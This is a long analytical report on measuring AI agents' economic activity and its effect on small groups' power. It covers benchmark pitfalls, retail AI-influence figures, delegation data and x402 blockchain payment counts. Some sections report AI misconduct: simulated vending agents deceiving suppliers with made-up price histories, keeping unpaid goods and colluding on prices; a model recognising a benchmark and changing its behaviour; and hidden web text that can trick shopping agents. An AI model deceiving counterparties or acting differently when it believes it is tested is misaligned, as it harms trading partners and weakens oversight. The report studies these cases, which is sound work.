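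The test conditions limit what can be concluded from this result. The institute disabled the models' cyber safeguards, so the results don't reflect what the models do in public use, according to *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). No security team was watching the network, and a set-up error gave the model a head start, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

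Where agents often fail, the relevant figure is the cost of a completed task:

cost per completed task = (cost of one attempt + cost of checking it) ÷ success rate.

Android Developers' *Leaderboard Archive* shows that GPT-6 Astra fully solved 28 percent of 30 programming tasks, at an average cost of $375.70 for the whole set. That is about $12.50 per attempt and $45 per solved task. If a person also spends half an hour checking each attempt, at $80 an hour, the cost per solved task rises to $188. Most of that cost is for the person's time, and a small group has little time to spare. The average attempt got 82 percent of the way to a solution, so a score that gave partial credit would hide this problem.

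Cost per task is a useful signpost because it distinguishes work that five people can afford from work that still takes an organization's budget. Almost anyone can pay $168, but most small groups can't pay $3 million a year. An analyst could set a threshold in advance, such as a month of an accounting department's work for under $1,000, including the cost of checking it. But the indicator is fairly easy to distort. A developer can sell below cost to attract customers, and published figures usually include the cost of using the model but not the cost of the engineers who set it up.

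### How tests mislead

A model may have memorized a test's answers during training. OpenAI stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified, a standard programming test, for this reason and because some of its tasks were flawed (*Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified*, 2026). It recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. Less than five months later, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026) estimated that about 30 percent of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks were broken.

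Testing models on new problems partly addresses the risk that they have memorized the answers. GPT-6 Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a test of finding ways to use security flaws, but 39 percent on a version built from flaws discovered in the previous three months, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. Memorization may not explain the whole gap, because the recent flaws may also be harder.

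Recognizing a test can also lower a model's score. Claude Fable 5.2, one of the strongest models available, ranked only 12th on Vending-Bench 2 in November. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元, in *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), reported that the model recalled details of the benchmark's paper and suspected that bankrupt suppliers and complaining customers were part of a test. It placed only small orders, so it never got wholesale prices. The low rank is therefore poor evidence that the model would do badly in a real shop.

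Scores also depend on the software around the model. On ARC-AGI-3, which tests reasoning with unfamiliar interactive puzzles, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 percent with a set-up adapted to OpenAI's models and 70.3 percent with the standard one, according to the test's organizer, ARC Prize (quoted in Mowshowitz, *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, 2026). The higher score may be legitimate, since OpenAI had already raised an earlier model's score by changing two settings that any developer could change. The standard score is a better guide to what a small group would get without an engineer, while the higher score is a better guide to what it could get once someone shares a good set-up. But it would be a mistake to compare one model's tuned score with another's standard score.

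Simulations also leave out courts. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) described agents that coordinated prices by email until the one that had proposed a minimum price undercut it. In the September runs, Andon Labs found no collusion, but all three models deceived suppliers. Claude Opus 5.5 made up price histories, and GPT-6 Sol kept goods it hadn't paid for. A real supplier could sue or stop delivering, so some of the simulated profit is money a real business would have to give back.

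### From a completed task to power

The conclusion that a small group gains power because an agent can do the task rests on several assumptions that these tests don't establish.

One signpost is that agents can complete whole projects, not just single tasks. Suppose a project needs five tasks in a row and an agent completes each one unaided 46 percent of the time. If the failures are independent, it finishes the project unaided about 2 percent of the time (0.46⁵). Even at 79 percent per task, it would finish only about 31 percent of the time. Agents often succeed when people step in to fix problems, but then the group's output again depends on its members' working hours.

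The argument also assumes that small groups can use agents as well as large organizations can. OpenAI's usage data give some reason to doubt this. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues) found that use of Codex, OpenAI's agent tool, was nearly universal inside the company and lower and more uneven outside it. In the first half of 2026, a little over 10 percent of users ran three or more agents at once at some point in a week. By October, more than two-thirds of OpenAI's researchers had a daily peak that averaged at least four agents at once. Some of that difference is due to the later date and the kind of work, and small groups may catch up as the tools get easier to use.

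To gain the power of a large organization, a small group also needs customers, suppliers and banks to do business with it, and it must gain more from the same agents than its rivals do. The real-money businesses have so far found few customers, and competition reduced what each agent earned at the shared vending location. None of the tests included a large incumbent with a known brand, a legal department and more agents, or examined whether a group could turn its earnings into votes or authority.

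Disruption requires fewer of these assumptions, so the Zero Energy result is stronger evidence about small groups' power to disrupt than the vending results are about whether they can earn money. It does not show whether an attack would succeed against defenders who monitor the network and have their own agents.

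## The share of economic activity run by AI agents

Tests of agents show what people could do with them, but measuring actual use requires knowing what share of economic activity agents run. Published figures for that share differ by a factor of hundreds. Salesforce's *AI and agents account for $262 billion of 2025 holiday spend* reported that AI and agents drove about 20 percent of the world's online sales during the 2025 holiday season. Landymore (2026), in *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping*, reported that agents placed about $20 million of orders through the payment processor Stripe between Black Friday and Cyber Monday of 2026. Stripe had handled $40 billion over the same days a year earlier, which puts the agents' share at roughly 0.05 percent. Both figures could be accurate, because Salesforce counted sales that AI and agents drove, while the Stripe figure covers only orders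 that agents placed.

### Four levels of involvement

AI influences an activity when its output affects a person's decision, whether or not the person notices. It assists when someone asks for help and then acts on the answer. An agent executes an activity when a person decides what to do and the agent does it. An agent directs an activity when a person sets only a goal and a budget, and the agent decides what to do.

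| Level | Buying an office chair | Building a booking app for a dentist |
|---|---|---|
| Influenced | A shop's recommendation system puts a chair at the top of the page, and the buyer orders it | An AI-ranked search puts one code library first, and the programmer uses it |
| Assisted | The buyer asks a chatbot to compare three chairs, then orders one | The programmer asks for a calendar function, corrects it and installs it |
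| Executed on instruction | The buyer names the chair, and an agent places the order and pays | The programmer describes the calendar, and an agent writes, tests and installs it |
| Directed within a budget | An agent with $2,000 a month to equip an office decides to replace a chair, picks one and pays | An agent with $500 and the goal of fewer missed appointments decides to add reminders, buys a text-message service and releases the update |

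One purchase can pass through several levels, so an analyst should record only the highest. The shares for each level and the share of purchases made without AI then add up to 100 percent.

When AI agents only influence or assist, people still do the work. When agents execute tasks, someone still has to think of each task and describe it. When agents direct the work, people don't have to do that either, so five people could be responsible for hundreds of purchases a day that none of them had thought about.

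Survey answers also depend on how much of the shopping people hand over to AI. Wahba (2026), in *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test*, reported that 54 percent of adults had used AI for at least one shopping task, but only 23 percent trusted it to handle transactions for them. The lower figure measures trust rather than use, so it may include people who have never used an agent.

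### Sales and value added

The share also depends on whether the numerator and denominator measure sales or value added. Sales figures include the value of everything the seller bought from other firms. GDP sums value added, so it counts each dollar of production once.

Suppose an online shop buys 1,000 chairs from a manufacturer for $65,000 and sells them for $100 each. An AI recommendation service influences 200 of the orders and charges the shop $1 for each. For simplicity, the manufacturer and the AI company buy nothing from anyone else. The manufacturer's value added is then $65,000, the AI company's is $200 and the shop's is $34,800. These add up to the $100,000 the customers paid.

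| Measure | AI's part | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales influenced by AI | $20,000 | $100,000 | 20% |
| Value added by the AI company | $200 | $100,000 | 0.2% |
| Cost of the same work if people did it, at $3 an order | $600 | $100,000 | 0.6% |

The AI company's value added could understate what AI contributes. If the service charges the shop $1 an order for work that would otherwise have cost $3, the other $2 goes to the shop as profit or to customers as lower prices. The last row of the table allows for this, but an analyst would have to estimate the $3 because nobody pays it.

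Agent services are also an input to other firms, so adding the AI company's $200 to the shop's sales would count the fee twice, since the shop's prices already cover it. The double counting gets worse when agents hire other agents. If a customer pays one agent $100 for a job, that agent pays a second agent $100 to do it, and the second pays a third agent $100, the recorded agent transactions total $300, but the job adds at most $100 to GDP.

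Gross sales also include goods that customers later return. Salesforce estimated that returns from the 2025 holiday season had exceeded $181 billion, or 14 percent of purchases, by the time it published.

### How Salesforce arrives at 20 percent

Salesforce sells AI agents and other software to retailers, so it gains if the figure is high. It observes the activity of more than 1.5 billion shoppers directly, but it models the totals for the whole industry. In its method note, it mentions "several factors" that it uses to turn the platform data into industry figures but doesn't give their values.

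Salesforce's estimate of $336.6 billion in global spending during Cyber Week probably involves a lot of extrapolation. Its *AI and Agents Propel Cyber Week to Record $336.6B in Global Spend* (2025) reports nearly 61 million orders on the company's commerce platform that week. Even at $200 each, those orders would come to $12.2 billion, less than 4 percent of the total. Salesforce also gets data from its marketing and customer-service software, though, so its data may cover a larger share.

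The Cyber Week figures count an order as influenced by AI if AI played a part through personalized recommendations or conversational customer service. An order can therefore count toward the 20 percent without the shopper knowing that AI was involved. The measure is also older than shopping agents.

| Holiday season | Sales influenced by AI | All online sales | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $199 billion | $1.17 trillion | 17% |
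| 2024 | $229 billion | $1.20 trillion | 19% |
| 2025 | $262 billion | $1.29 trillion | 20% |

The 2023 figures come from Salesforce's report on that season and the 2024 figures from Salesforce (2025). A Salesforce executive told Digital Commerce 360, a trade publication, that predictive product recommendations were by far the most common use of AI in the 2023 season and that retailers had made them for years. OpenAI didn't let shoppers buy inside ChatGPT until September 2025. If the influence of ordinary recommendations stayed constant, everything new since 2023 added about three percentage points.

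Some sales counted as influenced by AI may also have come from shoppers who were going to buy anyway, as a commenter on RetailWire, another trade site, argued. A retailer could check by hiding the AI recommendations from a random tenth of its visitors and comparing their average spending with that of the other visitors.

Salesforce forecast that AI would influence $75.8 billion of sales, or 21 percent, during Cyber Week 2026, according to TMTPost's *赛富时预计2026年网络星期全球线上销售额达3570亿美元* (2026). After the week ended, The Agile Brand Guide's *The First Agentic Holiday Season* (2026) reported Salesforce's finding that one in five shoppers had started shopping with AI. This finding measures where people start shopping rather than the share of sales that AI influences, so it does not confirm the forecast.

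Salesforce's figure is useful because it comes out quickly. Its results for the week ending December 1, 2025 were published four days later. But it is one of the easiest indicators to inflate, because a company can raise it by relabeling an old recommendation system.

### Purchases that agents complete

Stripe's $20 million is the value of orders that agents placed, so it measures execution and perhaps some direction. It excludes orders that went through other payment companies, and it may miss orders where an agent paid with a shopper's saved card, as a person would. Ernie Tedeschi, Stripe's head of economic research, said the technology was three months old and that consumers who had used it seemed to be coming back. A low share this early is therefore weak evidence about the next few years.

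State of AI Report's *Will AI Agents Do Your Shopping?* proposes as a signpost a major retailer reporting that agents completed more than 5 percent of its online sales, excluding AI-assisted searches. No major retailer had published such a figure when the page was written, ahead of the October 2026 grading. Stripe's share would have to grow about a hundredfold to reach 5 percent. The signpost clearly defines the percentage and the total it is measured against, but retailers have a reason to blur the difference between sales that agents influenced and sales they completed. Crossing the threshold would also show only that shoppers use agents, and many of those shoppers might be buying from the largest companies.

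Faking completed orders costs more than relabeling software but is still fairly cheap. If a seller's agents bought $1 million of the seller's own goods and the payment company charged 3 percent, the direct cost would be $30,000. A count of agent orders is therefore more reliable if someone has checked that the buyers and sellers are independent.

Traffic data don't show AI's share of sales. Adobe's *U.S. Cyber Monday Hits Record $15.6 Billion Online* (2026) reports that visits to US retail sites from AI services rose 91 percent in a year and 1,373 percent in two years. These figures imply that growth slowed sharply, from about 670 percent in the first year. Adobe counts a visit when someone clicks a link, so a person is usually doing the shopping. Visitors from AI services were 72 percent more likely to buy than others, perhaps because many had already decided what to buy.

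Retailers often can't link visits by AI agents to sales. PYMNTS's *Retailers See AI Shoppers but Still Can't Connect Visits to Sales* (2026) describes a shopper who asks an agent to compare products, finds an unfamiliar retailer and then buys somewhere else. The first retailer sees the agent's visit but not the purchase, and the one that makes the sale may never learn that AI was involved.

### Delegation in Anthropic's data

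Outside shopping, the most detailed evidence comes from Anthropic's Economic Index, a series of studies of how people use its Claude models. Anthropic samples real sessions and uses automated classifiers to label what happened in each one, so the labels are model estimates.

The Anthropic Economic Index measures delegation mainly by the automation share, the percentage of conversations in which Claude completes a task with little or no user input. In the September 2025 edition, Anthropic found that 77 percent of business uses through its programming interface were automated, compared with about 50 percent of uses on the Claude.ai website.

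Many of these conversations would not count as execution by an agent. In the June 2026 edition, Anthropic (2026) explained that the automation share includes feedback loops, such as when a user asks Claude to edit an email and then to make it more casual. The user still decides whether to send the email, so Claude is only assisting.

The June edition also rated how much Claude decided for itself, on a scale from 1 to 5. Sessions in Claude Code, a tool for longer tasks, scored 0.37 points higher on average than conversations in chat and Cowork, Anthropic's tool for office work. About two-thirds of the difference arose because people delegated more when doing the same kinds of task. The median chat or Cowork conversation that produced a blog post took 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session that did so contained one human prompt. Among sessions using the same model,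 Sonnet, the gap was still 0.26 points. A better tool can therefore increase delegation even if the model doesn't improve, and test scores wouldn't show the increase.

These figures are shares of Claude use, not of the economy. If a business gave Claude 1 percent of its work and 77 percent of that was automated, Claude would be automating 0.77 percent of the business's work. Each conversation also counts equally, whatever it is worth. Building an app takes more than three times as much computing, measured in units of text, as the median work conversation, while a typical explanation takes about a fifth as much. An app therefore takes at least 15 times the computing of an explanation but has the same weight in the automation share.

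Trends within one product can also mislead. Anthropic (2026) reported in its March edition that coding tasks were moving from Claude.ai to more automated work through the API. If the people who delegate most leave Claude.ai, the share of automated use there can fall while overall delegation rises.

### Official statistics

Statistical offices don't yet fill these gaps. *The Agentic Economy* (Gondauri and Batiashvili, 2026) looked for signs of an economy run partly by agents, using public data on AI adoption, investment, industrial robots and electricity. It says that comparable data on the tasks firms delegate to AI are not yet available globally, and that it doesn't measure full delegation to agents.

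The closest official figures to this share are AI adoption rates from Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office, and from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Gondauri and Batiashvili treated these rates as reported facts but did not combine them, because they cover different populations and use different definitions. They also kept forecasts of electricity use and jobs separate from measurements.

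An adoption rate measures the share of firms that use agents, which can be very different from the share of economic activity that agents run. In an economy of 100 firms, one might account for half of all activity. If only that firm uses agents, and it uses them for everything, adoption is 1 percent but agents run 50 percent of activity. If instead only the other 99 firms use agents, each to book one meeting a month, adoption is 99 percent but agents run almost none of the activity.

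### Decisions as a measure of control

Some researchers would rather measure who makes decisions than who makes sales. The position paper *Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose influence over society without any sudden AI takeover. As AI replaces human labor and thinking, it can weaken explicit controls such as voting and consumer choice. It can also weaken a less visible protection, which is that institutions need people to function. For example, a state that depends on its citizens' work and taxes has a reason to treat them well even between elections. Losses of influence in one area can spread to others, because economic power shapes culture and politics.

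One proposal is to track AI's share of economic and institutional decisions. A public dashboard, *Tracking AI Influence*, builds on this idea by collecting indicators of AI's influence on economic, cultural and social systems, along with recent news.

The share of decisions made by AI also depends on how decisions are counted. An advertising system may choose millions of ads in an hour, while a board of directors spends months on one merger. If every decision counts equally, AI already makes nearly all of them. Weighting decisions by the money involved would help in business, but it would work poorly for court rulings or school admissions.

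The online post *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* raises a more basic objection, that many proposed metrics don't separate empowering uses of AI from disempowering ones. If everyone used AI to write all their code, people might have lost control of their software or might be getting more of what they want. The same adoption figure could come from a designer who can now build her own products or from a company that has replaced its designers.

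The post suggests supplementing the adoption figures with other evidence. Researchers could interview people who use AI in a particular job, or ask them directly whether they feel disempowered. They could apply formal measures of power, which roughly estimate how well someone could achieve a wide range of goals from their current position. They could also ask whether people can predict what the system will do. By that standard, an artist who can realize a particular vision has more power than one who picks the best of several generated images.

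Another remedy is an experiment in which researchers send the person supervising an AI system some cases that should be rejected, and count how many get through. Suppose five founders approve their agents' payments, and a tester adds 100 invoices for goods that nobody ordered. If the founders stop 95 of them, they control the money, but if they stop only five, the agents are in effect spending without supervision. A commenter on the post warns that such tests miss failures caused by incentives, such as when supervisors notice a problem but fear being held liable if they act on it.

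In its June survey, an example of self-reporting, Anthropic linked the answers of about 9,700 Claude users to samples of their sessions. People who used Claude in more automated ways were more optimistic about AI's effect on their pay, job security and autonomy over the next year. This is some evidence that delegation can empower people, but Anthropic couldn't rule out that AI enthusiasts delegate more. The survey also reached few of the people AI might displace. About 30 percent of respondents worked in computing and mathematics, compared with 4 percent of US workers, and someone whose employer had replaced them with an agent might not use Claude at all.

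### Who controls the agents

Even a perfect measure of human control wouldn't show which people have it. Suppose agents run 20 percent of an economy's value added, and small groups produce 20 percent of the total, including the agent-run part. If small groups control 40 percent of the agent-run part, the ratio of that share to their share of the total is 2, which fits the leveling hypothesis. If they control 5 percent, the ratio is one quarter, which fits the concentration hypothesis. A ratio near 1 fits parity. Agents run 20 percent of value added in all three cases.

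The ratio should move fairly early because use comes before earnings, but it is weaker evidence than a change in small groups' share of the whole economy.

The evidence published so far mostly concerns large companies. PYMNTS's *Amazon Wins 59% of AI-Assisted Purchases as Checkout Becomes the Prize* (2026) suggests that AI-assisted shopping favors the biggest retailer. But many independent sellers use Amazon, so the 59 percent doesn't show who kept the income. Testing whether AI favors Amazon would also require comparing that figure with Amazon's share of purchases made without AI. Salesforce named the jewelry chain Pandora and the appliance maker SharkNinja among the users of retail agents for the 2025 season. Companies with their own agents increased sales by 6.2 percent, compared with 3.9 percent for the rest, though firms that were already growing may have been more likely to buy agents.

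A user and a supplier can also share control of an agent. Meta's Muse agents are free to use, and Landymore reported that Meta hopes to cover their cost with fees on the purchases the agents make. In payment data, a million people with such agents would look like a million small buyers. Yet if Meta can influence which sellers the agents prefer, it has gained power over all those purchases. An analyst should therefore record both who sets an agent's goals and budget and who can change how it behaves.

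No single institution has all the data for this division.

| Holder | What it can record | What it usually lacks |
|---|---|---|
| AI developers | Accounts, spending on agents, tasks delegated | The customer's sales and number of staff |
| Payment companies | Amounts, buyers, sellers and, for some orders, whether an agent paid | Number of staff, and which accounts have the same owner |
| Tax and statistical offices | Receipts, payroll, registered owners | Which activity agents ran |

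A statistical office could combine these records if each account carried a business tax number, and could publish totals by firm size without naming anyone. It would also have to trace ownership, or a large company with 200 subsidiaries would look like 200 small groups. It would have to link contractors to the firms they work for too, because payroll records leave them out.

Extending surveys like Anthropic's would be faster but rougher. Respondents could say how many people work in their organization, including contractors, and whether their agents can spend money without approval. Anthropic could then compare how much small and large organizations delegate to agents, at least among Claude users.

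## Accounts and payments held by AI agents

Shops and AI companies keep most data on agents' purchases private, but some agents pay on public blockchains, where anyone can count the payments within minutes. A payment also shows more than a test score does, because someone has trusted the agent with money. Counts of agents' accounts and payments would therefore make a very early signpost, but they are also among the easiest indicators to fake.

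### Four senses of holding money

An agent can "have" money in four senses, and a count of agents' accounts means little until we know which one it uses.

In the most familiar case, an AI agent uses a person's account. OpenAI's Dots, personal assistants inside ChatGPT, work this way. *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026) reported that they can browse the web, send email and make purchases, depending on which accounts the user connects. *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026) added that they can sign in to websites through a password manager. On December 2, 2026, OpenAI extended Dots from its $100-a-month plan to its $20-a-month plan. Large organizations have them too, since Dots are on by default for ChatGPT Enterprise customers, according to OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*.

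OpenAI also offers a more controlled way to pay, described in Constantin (2026), *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’*. The user adds a card once, then reviews each purchase and approves it with a fingerprint or face scan. The card network issues a substitute card number, so neither the agent nor the shop sees the real one. These approvals limit how much a small group can delegate. At one approval a minute, five people doing nothing else could approve 2,400 purchases in an eight-hour day. OpenAI expects that users will eventually set limits on spending, categories or time periods and leave the purchases to the agent.

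The cardholder is normally liable for these purchases. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) says the card's usual protections still apply to eligible disputes, such as a defective item. US law also caps a consumer's liability for unauthorized credit-card charges at $50, but a mistaken purchase by an agent the user authorized may not count as unauthorized. A Visa executive quoted by American Bazaar said the company would still ask whether the customer intended the purchase and whether the merchant processed it correctly. The executive saw a possible gap in cases where both did their part but something went wrong "in the middle". For example, hidden text on a website might trick an agent into buying the wrong thing. Visa says it isn't obvious whether the user, the agent's operator, the model's developer or the merchant should then pay.

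In another arrangement, the user pays money into a wallet that a company controls, and the agent spends from it. *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) notes that such companies often fill many customers' wallets from one central fund. The company is responsible for keeping the money safe, and its contract with the user usually determines who pays for the agent's mistakes. If the company fails, the user may have to wait with its other creditors to be repaid.

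An agent can also control a cryptographic key, a secret number that authorizes transfers from a blockchain address. The blockchain accepts any payment with a valid signature, whether a person or an agent signed it, and no bank can reverse the transfer. Someone the agent harms could most obviously hold the person who set it up liable, but would have to find that person first. The agent rarely has complete control, because its owner may have a copy of the key and the issuers of some digital currencies can freeze an address.

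An AI agent would hold an account in the strongest sense if it were the legal account holder, meaning that it owned the money, owed the debts and could be sued. Banks open accounts for people and legal entities, and an AI agent is neither. The nearest thing today is a company whose owners let an agent run its bank account, but the company is still the account holder and is liable.

| Sense | Does it exist now? | Who owns the money | Who is liable for a bad purchase |
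|---|---|---|---|
| Uses a person's account | Yes, for example OpenAI's Dots | The user | Usually the user, with card protections for some disputes |
| Spends from a wallet a company keeps | Yes | The user, or the company with a debt to the user | Depends on the contract |
| Controls a cryptographic key | Yes | Whoever set up the agent, in most cases | Probably that person, if anyone can find them |
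| Is the legal account holder | No | The agent | The agent |

### How an x402 payment works

Most public data on agents' payments come from x402, a system that the cryptocurrency company Coinbase built in 2025 for paying inside an ordinary web request. It uses error code 402, "Payment Required", which had gone almost unused since the web's engineers reserved it in 1997. Payments are usually in a stablecoin, a digital token that its issuer tries to keep at a fixed value, such as one dollar.

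Suppose an agent wants a weather forecast that costs 2 cents.

1. The agent's software asks the seller's server for the forecast.
2. The server answers with code 402, the price and the address to pay.
3. The agent's wallet signs an authorization to transfer 2 cents to that address.
4. A company known as a facilitator checks the signature, sends the transfer to the blockchain and pays the network's fee, or gas.
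5. The blockchain records the transfer, and the server sends the forecast.

The recorded payment is one settlement. Card fees would make such a purchase impractical. *The Web4 Agent Economy* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) cites Stripe's standard US rate of 2.9 percent plus 30 cents, which would make the fee on a 2-cent forecast 15 times its price. Most x402 payments are about this small. According to figures from Chainalysis, a blockchain analysis company, reported in FintecDaily's *1.38 亿笔链上支付之后，AI Agent 到底在买什么？* (2026), 87 percent of the payments on one blockchain were between a hundredth of a cent and 10 cents.

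Two features of the design make the count hard to interpret. A simple script can complete the five steps, and its payment leaves the same record as an agent's. The payer also doesn't pay the gas, so sending a million payments may not cost much more than sending one.

### Following the money on Base

Ling and colleagues examined x402 payments made from September 17, 2025 to June 23, 2026 on Base, a blockchain associated with Coinbase. They counted transfers of the stablecoin USDC that carried the right type of authorization and went through one of 30 known facilitators. They found 136.7 million settlements worth a total of $44.1 million, an average of about 32 cents each.

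To find out how many of these were real purchases, the value-closure test checks whether the money ever left the payer's control. It first groups linked wallets into clusters. Wallets are linked if one funder supplied them all and funds almost nobody else, or if their addresses share a pattern too unlikely to be chance. Sharing an exchange or another service with many unrelated customers doesn't count as a link. The test then follows the money from the funder to the paying wallets, to the recipient and onward.

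In the largest cluster, a funder gave 337 wallets $40 or $50 each. The wallets made 31.6 million payments to a single recipient, which received $415,765 and sent $408,848 (98 percent) back to the funder, so the same dollars circulated many times. A funder may have good reasons to supply hundreds of agents' wallets, but someone has to set up the return transfer deliberately, because a facilitator never routes a seller's income back to the buyer's funder.

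Ling and colleagues sorted every settlement into one of three categories.

| Category | What the record proves | Settlements | Share of settlements | Share of value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fictitious | A wallet paid itself, or no money ever left the cluster | 29.0 million | 21.20% | 54.08% |
| Internal | Payer and recipient belong to one linked cluster, but some money left it | 87.2 million | 63.78% | 16.82% |
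| Unattributed | No traced link between payer and recipient | 20.5 million | 15.02% | 29.09% |

The fictitious payments are wash trading, in which someone pays themselves, directly or through linked accounts, to make activity look larger than it is. Nearly all came from wallets that paid themselves. Three wallets did so 27.1 million times in November 2025, then all stopped within two seconds of each other.

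The internal payments are harder to judge. They include even those of the cluster with 337 wallets, because a little of its money went elsewhere. A company that keeps wallets for thousands of honest customers might also record their purchases this way, as a payment processor moves money between its own ledgers. Ling and colleagues therefore concluded only that nobody should count the payments as purchases between independent parties, and didn't accuse these operators of faking.

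The value of independent payments is between $187,861 and $20.3 million. The upper figure includes every payment that the record doesn't show to be fictitious. The lower figure, or $671 a day, includes only unattributed payments to services in Coinbase's public catalog. It may still be too high, because two wallets can have the same owner without leaving a trace, or too low, because the catalog leaves out private services.

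The finding that most settlements are internal or fictitious is more robust than the dollar range. Some clusters were identified by shared funding alone, without a further sign such as money returning to the funder. If all of those were independent businesses, internal and fictitious payments would still make up 72 percent of settlements by count, down from 85 percent.

### When honest customers are bots

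Investigators looking for fake trading in other markets usually start with signs of automation, but legitimate payments on x402 can show the same signs. A wallet that pays the same amount every ten seconds, day and night, would be suspicious in a digital art market, but on x402 it may belong to an agent buying a fixed-price data feed. It is also normal for x402 wallets to share a funding source, because one owner or wallet company may fund many agents.

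On Base, short-lived wallets are less likely than longer-lived ones to be behind fictitious or internal payments, even though a short life is another traditional warning sign. Only about 2 percent of the wallets behind such payments were active on only one day, compared with 73 percent of all paying wallets. The operators behind these payments set up their wallets to last, while many real users try a service once and leave.

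The timing of payments can help identify fictitious ones. Buyers of services in the public catalog had a strong daily rhythm, while wallets behind fictitious payments were almost equally active at every hour. But a daily rhythm suggests that people are deciding when to buy, so an analyst who counted only wallets with such a rhythm would exclude the agents that work most independently of their owners.

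Ling and colleagues also trained statistical models to classify the unattributed payers by their behavior. Seven people labeled a sample of 500 payers as organic, manufactured or ambiguous, and the models were trained on the 438 clear cases. The models classified 88 percent of the unattributed payers as behaving like manufactured ones. This result is much weaker evidence than the tracing of payments, because the labelers may have shared the common bias against bots.

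### The price of 136.7 million payments

Reproducing the whole count would take about $355,583 worth of gas by a rough estimate, or a quarter of a cent per payment. A second method, which sampled fees month by month, gave $142,996. In either case, the facilitators would pay for the gas. The operator of the 337-wallet cluster made 31.6 million payments and lost at most $6,917, the amount that never returned to the funder.

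Faking payments brings real rewards, though their value is hard to estimate. Public indexes rank services by completed payments, and promoters of some tokens cite payment counts as a reason to buy. Faking costs almost nothing directly, and there is little sign of a penalty, so it is easily profitable. Ling and colleagues called the settlement count a Goodhart metric for this reason.

On January 1, 2026, Coinbase, which relayed nearly two-thirds of the settlements, began charging a fee for each one. The daily count fell by about 684,000, its largest sustained fall in the period. The timing is consistent with a count that depended on free payments, but even real customers might buy less when prices rise. Some large groups of wallets were also shutting down within days of the change, so the fee may not explain the entire drop.

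The number of payers had been shrinking for months before the fee, even while payments soared.

| Period | Paying wallets | Payments per wallet | Total payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 175,234 | 23 | 4.0 million |
| November 2025 | 118,764 | 541 | 64.3 million |
| December 2025 | 46,791 | 920 | 43.0 million |
| January 2026 | 14,581 | 832 | 12.1 million |
| 30 days to early August 2026 | 16,892 | 689 | 11.6 million |

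The last row comes from Jin and colleagues, who used a slightly different list of facilitators. The October and January totals are products of the two columns before them. A high number of payments per wallet isn't suspicious in itself, because a single agent might well buy 900 data queries a month. But if agents were gaining new users, the number of paying wallets should have grown. Instead, it fell by 73 percent between October and December, while total payments rose more than tenfold.

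### Why published totals differ

TRM Labs, a company that traces cryptocurrency, used different filters on a wider set of data. It counted 198.9 million settlements worth $52.7 million on Base, Solana and Polygon since May 2025 (Hodge 2026, *Who's Actually Paying?*). The total fell to $25.62 million after TRM removed wallets that paid themselves, bulk payments from one or two payers, and sellers with fewer than ten distinct buyers.

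TRM then estimated how much of the remaining value came from agents rather than ordinary scripts. Its permissive test counted a payer as a possible agent if its payments averaged less than a dollar and varied in size. The strict test also required activity over several months and either an entry in a public registry of agents or payments to more than one seller. Payers that passed accounted for 0.6 percent of the remaining value under the strict test and 7.5 percent under the permissive one, or roughly $150,000 and $1.9 million over 16 months.

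These tests rely on agents shopping around, so they miss any agent that repeatedly buys one thing at a fixed price. They would also count a script that varied its payments at random as an agent. The percentages therefore depend on two particular definitions, and the true share could lie outside their range.

After removing the wash trading and tests they identified, Visa and the data company Artemis reported a smaller total of $15.0 million in 109.6 million transactions up to April 21, 2026. Visa paid for the research and sells competing and complementary payment services. The research summary mistakenly gives the average payment as a fraction of a cent, but its own totals work out to about 14 cents.

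| Measurement | Blockchains | Period | What remains | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ling and colleagues, all | Base | September 2025 to June 2026 | Everything through known facilitators | $44.1 million |
| Ling and colleagues, upper bound | Base | Same | Payments not proved fictitious | $20.3 million |
| Ling and colleagues, lower bound | Base | Same | Unattributed payments to catalog services | $187,861 |
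| TRM, all | Base, Solana, Polygon | May 2025 to September 2026 | Everything through known facilitators | $52.7 million |
| TRM, screened | Same | Same | Sellers with ten or more buyers, without self-payments and bulk flows | $25.62 million |
| Visa and Artemis | Mostly the same three | May 2025 to April 2026 | Payments not identified as wash trading or tests | $15.0 million |

The different periods and blockchains explain some of the gap, and the different filters explain much of the rest. TRM's filter and Ling's exclude different payments, even though TRM's $25.62 million looks close to Ling's upper bound. For example, Ling and colleagues classified payments to a recipient with 337 linked wallets as internal. That recipient has far more than ten buyers, so it would pass TRM's screen unless TRM had already grouped the wallets. Visa and Artemis kept 109.6 million transactions, more than five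 times the number of unattributed transactions on Base. They included other blockchains, which accounts for part of the difference, but their filter probably also let through many internal payments.

The total depends even more on which transfers are counted as x402 than on the later filters, and readers can't tell which rule was used from the label "agent payments" alone. Over the same 280 days on Base, counting every USDC transfer from any address that had ever relayed an x402 payment would give $42.3 billion. Counting every transfer with the right type of authorization would give $772 million, and also requiring a known facilitator reduces that to $44.1 million.

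Even counts of payments on the same blockchain conflict. FintecDaily reported that Chainalysis had counted just over 138 million payments on Base by September 2026, only slightly more than Ling and colleagues had counted by late June. Yet Jin and colleagues counted 11.6 million in one month between those dates. Chainalysis must have used a narrower rule for what to count, so an analyst who joined its total to Ling and colleagues' would wrongly conclude that growth had stopped.

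### Registering an agent

Some agents have a public identity as well as a wallet. ERC-8004, a standard introduced on the Ethereum blockchain in January 2026, lets anyone register an agent and link it to a file that lists its services and a payment address. A second registry records customer feedback. The standard also provides for a registry of independent checks on agents' work, but *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) found none in operation by May.

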